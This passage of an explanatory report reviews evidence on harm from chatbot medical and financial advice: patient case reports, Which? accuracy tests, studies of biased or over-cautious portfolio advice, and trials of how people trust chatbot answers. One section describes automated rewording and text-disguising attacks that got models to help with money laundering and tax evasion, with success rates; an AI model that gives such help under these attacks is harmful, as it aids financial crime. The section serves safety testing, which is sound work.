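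The evidence about the crisis banner also stands. OpenAI has changed the product since January, so users may now get different results. Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the replication.

### Patients who came to harm

The best-known injury involves a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide, bought online, for three months after reading on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride. He went to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him, and soon began to hallucinate. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger et al., 2025) reports that his blood bromide was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

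The blood test leaves little doubt that bromide made him ill, but the evidence linking his illness to ChatGPT is weaker. His doctors never saw the conversation, so they do not know what he asked or whether the answer was about food. They think, based on the timing, that he used version 3.5 or 4.0, both long outdated. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

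A Swiss case is better documented because the doctors obtained part of the conversation. A man in his sixties had episodes of double vision after a heart procedure. His specialist called them harmless after-effects but told him to see a doctor or go to the emergency department if they came back. When they did, he asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether visual disturbance was possible after the procedure. Its answer was that this was possible and usually temporary, and that he should tell his doctor.

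The patient stayed at home for about 24 more hours, until he had a third episode. Saenger, Hunger and colleagues (2024) report in *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* that he had had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain that can precede a stroke. He went home two days later with no lasting damage.

The information in ChatGPT's answer was accurate, but the answer left out the possibility of a stroke, which makes this a harm of omission. When the doctors asked directly whether the symptom could be a stroke, the model strongly recommended immediate care. The report's title blames only ChatGPT, but the specialist had also reassured the man, who told doctors he had hoped for an answer that would save him the trip. The chatbot probably contributed to the delay, but he might have waited anyway.

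Most other reports come from the press, and they give less detail about what the chatbot told the patient:

- In Delhi, a 45-year-old man developed Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe reaction that damages the skin, after taking HIV drugs on a chatbot's advice, as NDTV reported. He had bought a 28-day course without a prescription and taken it for seven days, according to De Sarkar (2026), in *Delhi man self-administers HIV preventive drugs on AI advice, critical*. Neither account identifies the chatbot or gives his question. The drugs are a plausible cause of the reaction, but a pharmacy also sold them to him without the required prescription.
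- In Hyderabad, a kidney-transplant patient reportedly stopped her medicines at a chatbot's suggestion and lost the transplant. A man with diabetes reportedly developed dangerously low sodium after a chatbot advised him to give up salt. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, lists both as alleged cases involving ChatGPT. Stopping transplant medicines can certainly cause rejection, but no published conversation shows what ChatGPT told her.
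- In Ireland, a 37-year-old man put off seeing a doctor about a sore throat because ChatGPT told him cancer was unlikely, according to OECD's *ChatGPT's Misleading Medical Advice Delays Cancer Diagnosis* (2025). Doctors found late-stage cancer of the oesophagus months later. The record does not show how far the cancer had spread when he first asked, so the harm done by the delay is unknown.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1609* (2026) records a lawsuit in which a Florida pastor alleges that GPT-4o discouraged him from going to hospital before doctors found blood clots in his lungs.

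### Why case reports cannot give a rate

Calculating an injury rate requires knowing how many people asked for advice and how many were harmed. OpenAI's counts of people with health questions give a rough idea of how many ask ChatGPT, but nobody has a reliable count of those harmed.

Many injuries go unrecorded. The man with bromide poisoning did not at first tell doctors that he was taking anything, and another patient might never have mentioned a chatbot. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) says that poison centres and emergency departments are seeing patients who acted on chatbot advice about drug interactions, but gives no number. Journals also favour unusual cases, so a rare poisoning is more likely to be published than a heart attack that a patient treated as indigestion for six hours.

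The records can also overstate the harm. The press coverage behind the Hyderabad entry also mentions the bromide case, so a careless count would include that man twice. OECD's *Study Finds ChatGPT Health AI Fails in Emergency Medical Triage* (2026) lists the ChatGPT Health test as an incident, with injury and death as the types of harm, although all the patients in the test were fictional.

Even a complete list of injuries would not show whether chatbots make people less safe overall, because some of the injured patients would have delayed care or taken the wrong drug without a chatbot. Chatbots may also prevent harm. In TechRadar's *We almost let my dad sleep through a stroke*, a family credits ChatGPT with persuading them to act. Incident databases collect injuries, so they omit cases where a chatbot helped a patient reach hospital in time.

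Hospitals could collect better evidence by asking every patient who arrives late with a stroke or heart attack whether they consulted a chatbot first, and requesting the conversation. They would need to ask patients who arrived promptly too, because if chatbot use were equally common in both groups, the late patients' conversations would be weak evidence that chatbots caused the delays.

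## How financial advice from models goes wrong

In published tests, general chatbots have quoted outdated tax rates, recommended portfolios that suited clients poorly, and given different answers to people who differed only in race or gender. However, most of the clients in these tests were fictional, and there is very little evidence of how much money real customers have lost.

### Wrong rules and figures

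The British consumer organisation Which? has tested general chatbots at least twice. In September 2025 it put 40 questions about money, law, health and travel to six AI tools, and its experts marked the 228 answers. One question contained a deliberate mistake: "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" The allowance for ISAs, which are tax-free savings and investment accounts, was £20,000 a year.

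Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that researchers asked chatbots how to invest a £25,000 allowance, when the tax authority's limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice on investing the full £25,000. Someone who followed it could have broken the tax authority's rules by paying in too much. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure. When the researchers asked how to claim a tax refund, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to companies known for high fees as well as to the free government service.

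Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* reports overall scores ranging from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity. These scores cover all four subjects, not just financial advice.

In a 2026 test that covered only money, Which? asked the free versions of five tools 15 common questions on subjects such as pensions, debt and mortgages. Gemini scored highest for accuracy, at 67%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity scored lowest, at 58%. These are average marks, so 58% does not mean that 42% of the answers were wrong. The tools did best on questions whose answers are easy to find online, such as the value of the state pension.

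Some errors could easily have cost a user money. ChatGPT recommended a savings product that does not exist. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. The rate on shares for higher-rate taxpayers rose from 20% to 24% that month, so a higher-rate taxpayer with a taxable gain of £10,000 who relied on the old rate would have set aside £2,000 instead of £2,400.

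The tools also tended to give American answers unless the question mentioned the UK. When asked about travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions, ChatGPT and Gemini answered that insurers look back 60 to 180 days, but British insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years. A traveller who followed the American rule might not declare last year's heart trouble, and would discover the mistake only when the insurer refused her claim.

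Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT gave different results in its own tests with web search on. The sample is too small to rank the tools. Perplexity came first in 2025 and joint last in 2026, though the questions had changed. But a few questions are enough to show that free chatbots make this kind of error. Web search helps only partly, because it can also bring in poor sources. For the question about investing, AI Overviews linked to a YouTube video of an American enthusiast promoting shares.

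Models' arithmetic seems to have improved more than their judgement. In *ChatGPT as a Financial Advisor*, Schlosky and Raskie (2025) gave ChatGPT-4o 21 personal finance scenarios from earlier research and had experts assess the answers. Gies College of Business (2026) summarised the result in the headline of *From ChatGPT-3.5 to 4.0* as "better math, same financial risks". Both ChatGPT versions are now outdated.

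### Facts the client leaves out

A model can get tax rates right and still give unsuitable advice if it has too little information about the client. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 1,000 US adults to write the messages they would send to a chatbot for advice on spending and investing. Their descriptions of their finances averaged 43 words. Only 65% contained a specific number, and only 34% contained a dollar amount.

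The researchers simulated 1,000 lives to find out what would happen to people who followed advice based on such messages. Each simulated person starts at 22 with no savings. Every year, the program picks a message by a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces any figures in it with the simulated person's own. GPT-5.2, a general model, answers the message in 200 words or fewer. A smaller model converts the answer into amounts to spend, save and invest. The program then draws random changes in pay, employment and share prices before the next year begins.

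They also ran the simulation with a detailed prompt of their own, which listed the person's age, income, savings and work history. With ordinary messages, simulated people who lost their jobs cut their spending by about half, even though they had savings to draw on. With the detailed prompt, they cut back less and their spending recovered sooner.

The model also relied less on rules of thumb when it had more information. Multiples of 10% made up 31% of the saving rates it recommended in response to ordinary messages, but 15% with the detailed prompt. The detailed prompt also included instructions to act as a trained professional and apply economic theory, so the extra facts may not account for all of the improvement.

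Real chatbots sometimes ask the user questions, but the simulation did not let the model do this. When Which? asked how much it could borrow for a mortgage, ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked for the user's salary and deposit. Gemini and AI Overviews at first asked only for the salary.

A model can partly make up for missing facts with general precautions. Only 6% of the survey respondents mentioned emergency savings or ready cash, but 83% of GPT-5.2's answers did. One answer to a 22-year-old included advice to pay off expensive debt before investing, although the message had not mentioned any debt. That advice could have helped the man described at the start, who had £20,000 in savings and £6,000 on a credit card. But it would not have protected his deposit, because the model would still have had no information that he was about to buy a flat.

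Kiplinger's *We Gave AI Chatbots 5 Financial Challenges. Here's How They Did* compared chatbots with certified financial planners on fictional cases, and found that the chatbots' advice was often sound but missed the personal side of the decision. Human planners may be better at drawing out personal details.

### Badly judged risk

A model may recommend too much or too little risk even when it has a full description of the client. Researchers at King's Business School and Rennes School of Business gave descriptions of ten fictional wealthy clients to 190 professional advisers and nine language models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. For each client, the adviser or model chose one of seven portfolios with different levels of risk.

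Most of the models chose safer portfolios than the advisers did, according to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026). With the most cautious model, £100,000 would grow to an estimated £189,100 over 20 years, which is £41,600 less than the £230,700 under the advisers' average recommendation.

A small difference in annual return is enough to produce a gap of this size, because each year's growth adds to the sum that grows the next year:

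final value = starting sum × (1 + annual return)^years

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the better portfolio earns 7% a year. After 20 years, £100,000 becomes £100,000 × 1.07²⁰, or about £387,000. A shortfall of £42,000 would leave £345,000, which corresponds to a return of 6.4%, only 0.6 of a percentage point lower. The returns in the King's study were lower than 7%, so a similar shortfall required a larger difference:

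| | Better portfolio | Safer portfolio | Difference in annual return | Shortfall after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 7.0% a year, £387,000 | 6.4% a year, £345,000 | 0.6 points | £42,000 |
| King's study | 4.3% a year, £230,700 | 3.2% a year, £189,100 | 1.0 points | £41,600 |

An investor would struggle to notice a one-point difference in a single year, since share prices can move by more than that in a day.

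The more cautious portfolios here had lower expected returns but were not much steadier, which weakens the case for recommending them. *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025), an earlier version of the study, compares the seven portfolios on the scale. On ten-year assumptions, each step towards caution lowered the expected return by about 1.07 percentage points a year but reduced volatility, a measure of how widely returns swing, by only about 0.35 points.

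The choice of model made a large difference. The earlier version covered two models that are now old, Gemini 2 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o. When the prompt gave no information about the adviser, Gemini 2 Flash-Lite chose portfolios that were on average 1.15 steps safer than the advisers', at a cost of about £49,000 per £100,000 over 20 years. GPT-4o's portfolios were only 0.19 steps safer, which cost about £7,900. In the published version, some newer models recommended more risk than the advisers did, and one configuration of GPT-5.2 closely matched the advisers' overall spread of recommendations.

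A model's recommendations can be similar to advisers' on average but still be unsuitable for individual clients. If an adviser recommends portfolio 2 to a nervous retiree and portfolio 6 to a young entrepreneur, a model that recommends portfolio 4 to both has the same average but suits neither. Most of the models varied their recommendations less than the advisers did in response to differences in clients' circumstances.

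However, "too cautious" here means more cautious than the surveyed advisers, whose choices are not a standard of correct advice. They worked for private banks in Western Europe, answered the survey in late 2019 and early 2020, and tended to project their own investment preferences onto clients. The safer portfolio might well be the right one for money that the client needs next year.

Advisers also charge fees. A typical fee of 1% a year would reduce the client's final amount from £230,700 to about £190,300, almost the same as the £189,100 from following the most cautious model. If the fee were above 1.03% a year, the client would end up with more money by following that model. This comparison assumes the model is free and covers only investment returns, not other services such as tax planning.

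Ordinary Americans might take more risk if they followed a model's advice. In the simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues, GPT-5.2 recommended holding an average of about 65% of savings in shares. A third of the survey respondents held no shares at all, and the rest held about 40%. The researchers concluded that following the advice would bring most people closer to what economic theory recommends.

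GPT-5.2 did less well at keeping risk steady over time. Suppose a saver wants 60% of her money in shares, and a rise in prices raises that to 66%. Under the economic model used for comparison, she would sell enough to return to about 60%. Earlier research suggests that real investors would typically undo about half of the change, ending up at 63%. GPT-5.2's recommendations left the portfolio at about 66%, probably because they mostly concerned new savings and not money already invested. The detailed prompt did not fix this.

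### Different advice for different people

Two people with the same finances may get different advice because they use different chatbots or describe themselves differently. University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* describes a test of both. The researchers gave ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity three scenarios, about emergency savings, retirement withdrawals and investing $300,000, and changed only the person's race and gender. They used the free versions during one week in August 2025 and compared a White man, a White woman and an African American man (Quartz, 2026).

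The chatbots recommended emergency funds ranging from $19,500 to $37,500. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger funds for women and African Americans. DeepSeek advised the African American man to put 75% of his portfolio in bonds, compared with 30% for the other two. Meta AI, by contrast, recommended the most bonds for the White woman and the most shares for the African American man.

Swarn Chatterjee, one of the researchers, suggested that a model might recommend a larger emergency fund for a minority man because he could take longer to find a new job. That would be a guess about him based on a group average, and following it would leave him less money to invest. The researchers still considered the chatbots' advice sound overall.

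A chatbot can answer the same question differently from one day to the next, so a test for bias needs many clients and repeated runs. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on 1,000 investor profiles created for the experiment, giving each profile to each model five times. The models had to choose a portfolio with 30%, 60% or 90% in shares.

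Each model gave the same answer all five times for between 83% and 92% of the profiles, so random variation was modest. Risk tolerance and the number of years until the investor needed the money had by far the most influence on the recommendations. The effects of gender and ethnicity were much smaller:

- **GPT 5.5:** the researchers detected no effect of either.
- **Claude Opus 4.7:** it recommended slightly riskier portfolios to women than to otherwise identical men, with no detectable effect of ethnicity.
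- **Gemini 3.1 Pro:** it recommended slightly safer portfolios to investors who were not White, with no clear effect of gender.

The choice of model mattered more. The three models agreed on only 73% of the profiles. For one well-paid 45-year-old man investing for retirement, the estimated chance that the model would recommend holding 90% in shares was 4% for GPT 5.5, 17% for Claude and 37% for Gemini. Gemini's figure fell to 27–29% if he was Black, Hispanic or Asian instead of White. The researchers chose a borderline client because small effects are easiest to see in such cases.

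These profiles stated the client's risk tolerance outright, so the models had little reason to guess it from gender or ethnicity. Ordinary messages leave more room for guessing. In simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues, messages written by women led to 4.1% less wealth at age 60 than messages written by men, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended fewer shares.

They then randomly added "I am a man" or a similar label to messages that did not reveal the writer's gender. About two-thirds of the difference in recommended shares came from what men and women wrote, and a third from the label alone. If a woman writes that she worries about losing money, a safer portfolio may suit her. The part from the label is harder to defend, because nothing else in the message changed.

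Experience with chatbots made at least as much difference as gender. Messages from people who had never used AI for financial advice led to 5.7% less wealth at 60, mostly because the model advised them to save less.

### Help with breaking financial rules

Some users ask for help with money laundering or tax evasion, and a model ought to refuse. *FINSAFETYBENCH* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 1,881 such requests, each in English and Chinese. Many come from Chinese court judgments or practice questions for a professional ethics exam. The requests cover 11 kinds of financial crime and three kinds of ethical breach, such as acting against a client's interests.

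The researchers tested five general models and XuanYuan, a Chinese model with 13 billion parameters adapted to finance. When they made the requests openly, the general models almost never complied, while XuanYuan complied more often. The researchers had kept only requests that Qwen2.5, one of the general models, consistently refused, so the general models' result is less reassuring than it looks.

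They then used three automated attacks, two that reword a request until the model complies and one that disguises the request's text. The table shows how often the attacks obtained full help with financial crimes when the requests were in English. The last column averages the two rewording attacks.

| Model | Type | All three attacks | Rewording attacks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | General | 32% | 34% |
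| XuanYuan 13B | Finance | 57% | 83% |
| InternLM3 8B | General | 72% | 88% |
| GLM-4 9B | General | 72% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | General | 88% | 86% |
| Mistral Small 24B | General | 94% | 94% |

Hou and colleagues suggest that financial training may have made XuanYuan more resistant to attacks, but the table gives little support for this. The average attack success rate was low mostly because disguised requests succeeded only 7% of the time. The researchers think XuanYuan probably followed the instructions for decoding the text and overlooked the request. Against the rewording attacks, it did about as badly as most of the general models. The researchers also did not compare XuanYuan with the general model it came from, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of financial training.

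Larger general models were vulnerable too. In a smaller test with one rewording attack, GPT-5.1 fully helped with 35% of the financial crimes and 67% of the ethical breaches, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with 89% and 71%.

#### Checking the answers

A bank can add a second model that checks questions and answers for breaches of the rules. In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small general model, to do this, using examples they generated from 3,120 Chinese regulatory documents. They tested it on 1,020 question-and-answer pairs that three financial experts had labelled.

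The F1 score combines precision and recall, as the NOHARM score does, so both false alarms and missed violations lower it. FinGuard's F1 score was 90.2 out of 100 on questions and 85.4 on answers. GPT-5.1 scored 74.3 and 64.1, and Qwen3-8B without the extra training scored only 16.7 and 22.9. FinGuard had an advantage over the others because its training examples and the test came from the same process.

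In 2.9% of the question-answer pairs, or about 30 cases, the question was harmless but the answer broke a rule. This matters for honest customers because a filter that checked only their questions would miss these answers. The figure does not measure how often this happens in practice, because most of the questions were designed to seek violations and some of the answers came from models with their safety training removed.

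Dou and colleagues also adapted FinGuard to ten policy documents from new sources, which raised its F1 score on questions about them from 68.4 to 93.6. But all 100 test questions broke the rules, so false alarms were impossible, and a checker that flagged every question would have scored 100. FinGuard's scores correspond to catching 52 violations before the adaptation and 88 after it.

FinGuard covers only Chinese rules as they stood when the researchers collected them, and the researchers did not test it against general attacks. A checker of this kind also cannot make advice suitable. The recommendation to put £20,000 into a share fund does not appear to break any rule, and a checker given only the conversation would have no information about the flat either.

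### The thin record of real losses

Little documented evidence shows customers losing money because of a model's advice. The Which? researchers asked the questions themselves, and the Georgia, King's and life-cycle studies used fictional or simulated clients. The £42,000 is a projection from assumed returns, not money anyone is known to have lost.

Incident records can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Give Inconsistent and Biased Financial Advice, Study Finds* lists the Georgia study as an incident with "realized harm", although the households in the study were fictional. The OECD's monitor had classified the ChatGPT Health test the same way, although its patients were also fictional.

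In the bromide case, doctors could measure the bromide in the patient's blood, but there appears to be no published account of a saver's loss that records both the chatbot's advice and what happened to the money. One reason may be that bad financial advice is hard to recognise from its result. Good investments can lose money, so a loss alone does not show that the advice was wrong. Bad advice may also go unnoticed when a reckless investment makes a profit, or when people do not realise that they missed out on growth.

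The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that such losses are rare. Tax mistakes would be easier to trace than poor investments, because there is a correct figure to compare with what the person paid.

### How financial harm differs from medical harm

Harm from medical advice can appear within hours, as with untreated ketoacidosis, or after months, as with the bromide poisoning. Financial harm often takes years to appear, which leaves more time to correct a mistake, but only if someone notices it. With the returns implied by the King's study, an investor who switched from the safer portfolio to the better one after ten years would finish about £22,000 behind, compared with £41,600 if she never switched.

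Money is also easier to replace than health. A saver who pays too little tax can pay the rest, perhaps with interest and a penalty. A company can compensate a customer for a financial loss, but it cannot restore a patient's lost kidney transplant. Some financial decisions are still hard to undo, such as cashing in a pension, and a person who discovers a shortfall at 70 has few working years left to make it up. Financial losses can also damage health, for instance if someone can no longer afford medicine or heating.

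Financial advice also differs from medical advice because investors affect one another through prices. If a chatbot advises a million savers to sell the same fund in the same week, the price may fall and each of them will get less, whereas recommending the wrong dose to one patient does not make the next patient's dose more dangerous. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024) warns that a small number of AI providers could lead investors to adopt similar strategies, known as herding.

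None of the tests described here measured herding, and their results offer mixed evidence about it. In the three-model experiment, GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the same portfolio for 94% of the profiles, while Claude disagreed with each of them on about a quarter. The risk also depends on the type of advice. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 mostly recommended funds that spread money across many companies, so its users would at least not all be buying the same few shares.

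A widely used model can repeat one mistake to a large number of people, even if its advice has no effect on prices. The private bankers in the King's study had an average of 39 clients each, so one banker's bad habit could affect only a few dozen people. An error in ChatGPT could reach far more before anyone noticed. OpenAI could correct it for all future users at once, but savers who had already acted on the advice might never hear about the correction.

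## How patients and savers use and trust the advice

In a large British trial, people who consulted a language model about a medical problem were no better at judging how urgently they needed care than people who used their usual sources. They were worse at naming what might be wrong, although the models did much better when researchers gave them the cases directly. There appears to be no comparable trial of financial advice, so the evidence on savers comes from surveys and people's ratings of written advice.

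### Trusting advice and following it

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, because a person can trust a chatbot and still ignore its advice, or distrust it and follow its advice when no other help is available. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

To measure this, researchers usually have people answer a question alone, then show them the model's advice and let them answer again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines four possible outcomes, which the table illustrates with invented numbers for 100 people.

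| | Switched to the model's answer | Kept their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right, first answer wrong (60 people) | 24 (correct reliance) | 36 (under-reliance) |
| Advice wrong, first answer right (40 people) | 10 (over-reliance) | 30 (correct self-reliance) |

Each rate uses only the people who could have made that mistake:

over-reliance = 10 / (10 + 30) = 25%

under-reliance = 36 / (24 + 36) = 60%

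*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) also divides the rate at which people follow right advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice, which here gives 40% / 25% = 1.6. A ratio of 1 would mean that people followed both equally often and so could not tell right advice from wrong.

A survey of trust cannot provide these figures, because people who trust a model more may accept more of both its good and its bad advice. People's stated preferences also may not affect their decisions. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants could donate real money to charity. They preferred a model's advice to a person's, but neither changed how much they gave. Donations depend largely on a person's values, though, so advice might have more influence on a medical or financial decision.

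### The Oxford trial

The best evidence on patients comes from a randomised trial led by the University of Oxford and reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and asked them to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten everyday scenarios.

Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants had to choose a level of care and name the conditions they had considered.

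Three of the four groups used a general model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group and also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
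|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one afterwards | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | below 44.2% | below 44.2% | below 44.2% |

The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than the people using models. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care, and only about 43% of all responses were right. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

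The scoring somewhat exaggerates the gap between models and people. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one relevant condition, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. But this cannot explain why the control group did better, since the same rule applied to them.

### Where the conversations went wrong

The table shows that the models named a relevant condition less often in conversation than when given the full scenario, and that participants then failed to pass on many of the good suggestions they received.

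To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed. One person with symptoms of gallstones did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In seven of the 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

The models also made mistakes. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this scenario came from bleeding around the brain. The model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, an important clue to a bleed, which partly justifies the different answers. The advice to lie down was still dangerous, because the symptoms both described can also mean meningitis.

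The models also made stranger errors. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia" in a message, though the country had little to do with the problem. In a single conversation, another recommended that a British participant call an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Even when a model suggested the right condition, the participant had to recognise it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants named in their final answers, 38.7% were correct. Participants were therefore only slightly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

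Some people asked questions that narrowed the answer, such as whether stress could be the cause. One justified a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". But others noticed a model's mistake and redirected the conversation, so lay people can sometimes correct errors.

Developers often test medical chatbots on simulated patients, which are language models playing the part of patients. When Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment this way, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants. The simulated patients' results in a given scenario also only weakly predicted how real people would do. A developer who relied on simulated patients could badly overestimate how much a product helps.

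The trial has two main limits. It took place between August and October 2024, and all three models are now outdated. Newer models may ask better questions, but another trial would be needed to show whether people do better with them. The participants were also reading about symptoms instead of feeling them. Someone in real pain would know where it hurt, but might be too frightened to describe it clearly.

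After the experiment, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes. But they had been no better than that group at choosing care and were worse at naming conditions, so their willingness to recommend the models was a poor guide to how much GPT-4o had helped them.

### When the model has all the facts

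A German trial avoided the problem of incomplete messages. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 600 lay people symptom descriptions written by real patients. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care, saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, and chose again. Ada is a specialised symptom-checking app but not a language model. The researchers had entered the full descriptions into both tools, so participants only had to read the results.

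The share of correct decisions rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada's advice. It stayed about the same with ChatGPT's advice (54.8% before and 54.2% after), and 83% of participants kept their first choice. Missing information therefore cannot be the only reason people gain little from a chatbot.

ChatGPT's advice also made people more cautious. When self-care was the right choice, 16.3% chose it before seeing the advice and only 8.1% afterwards. With Ada, a specialised app, the figure rose from 13.1% to 36.9%. This is a good result for Ada, but it is weak evidence about specialised language models, which work differently.

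The researchers recorded people's answers before and after the advice, so the trial should also have allowed over-reliance to be calculated, but the published counts are inconsistent. They include 170 people who started with a wrong answer and got correct advice from Ada, but only about 141 of the 301 people in the Ada group started with a wrong answer.

### Whether lay people can tell good advice from bad

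In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice inaccurate medical answers. They took questions and doctors' replies from an online health service and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the model's answers. In one experiment, 96 lay people then judged a mixture of answers without knowing who had written them.

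| Answer | Judged valid | Trust (out of 5) | Would follow it (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| Model, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

People were about as willing to follow the inaccurate answers as the accurate ones, and the differences in the last column could be due to chance. But "low accuracy" covered any answer that most of the physicians rated "maybe" or worse, so many of these answers may have been doubtful rather than dangerous. The doctors' replies were often hurried and badly typed, which may have lowered their scores. GPT-3 is also long outdated, although newer models make fewer mistakes that might be even harder to notice.

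A much smaller study, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), found a similar result. Five physicians gave the answers of three chatbots clearly different ratings, while ten lay people rated all three favourably.

#### The effect of a label

When people know that an answer comes from AI, they tend to trust it slightly less. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) reports that model-written text got an average trust score of 3.92 when labelled as human-written and 3.78 when labelled as AI-written. Experiments in the review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that people were less inclined to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's.

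Shekar and colleagues also varied the label, telling people that the answers came from a doctor, from AI or from a doctor with AI assistance. The "doctor" label raised trust in the model's accurate answers but not in its inaccurate ones.

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) ran a similar experiment on financial advice with 285 US adults in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*. They wrote three versions of each piece of advice, in the styles of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online forum, with the same facts, figures and recommendation. Some participants saw the true source label, some saw a false one and some saw none.

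People preferred the planner's style to the AI style on nine of ten measures, including trust and willingness to rely on the advice. Labelling AI-style advice as an expert's raised ratings of its overall quality by 0.47 standard deviations compared with no label, a moderate effect. A company could therefore make the same recommendation more persuasive by changing its style or attributing it to an expert.

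However, all the advice had the same content, so the experiment cannot show whether savers recognise bad advice. No one appears to have run a financial version of the experiment with accurate and inaccurate medical answers. Kapadia and colleagues also measured only what people intended to do with their money, not what they did.

None of these experiments compared the same answer under the labels "general chatbot" and "specialised medical AI", which is the comparison that matters most for specialised models. The "experts" were human doctors and planners. The closest evidence comes from 24 interviews in the German study, in which people considered Ada's data reliable because the app was an approved medical device, and considered ChatGPT's data too general. They were judging two different products, so the interviews suggest that a specialised label raises trust but cannot show by how much.

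### What young investors believe

In the FCA survey of investors and would-be investors aged 18 to 40, 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 47% who trusted television and radio, 46% the press and 29% social media influencers.

Many respondents were mistaken about their legal protection. Almost half (44%) believed that financial information from AI is regulated. About a third (32%) expected compensation from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme or the Financial Ombudsman Service if AI advice went wrong, although the FCA warns that users of general chatbots are not covered. Someone who expects compensation has less reason to check the advice or to limit the money they put at risk. The survey did not measure whether those who expected it took more risk.

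In the survey, 73% of respondents said that AI can give inaccurate information, and 38% would accept a decision based on AI alone. These figures add up to 111%, so at least 11% of respondents held both views. Reminding these people that AI can be wrong would probably achieve little.

### How often models add disclaimers

A medical disclaimer tells the user that the model is not a doctor or cannot replace one. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common medical questions to general-purpose models from several years. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. The study included only one model from 2022, but the share also fell across OpenAI's models, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5.

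Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately in 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. When the user was a patient or a relative, 95% of answers recommended consulting a professional, but only 14% included a disclaimer. A language model counted both, and it found such recommendations somewhat more often than human readers did.

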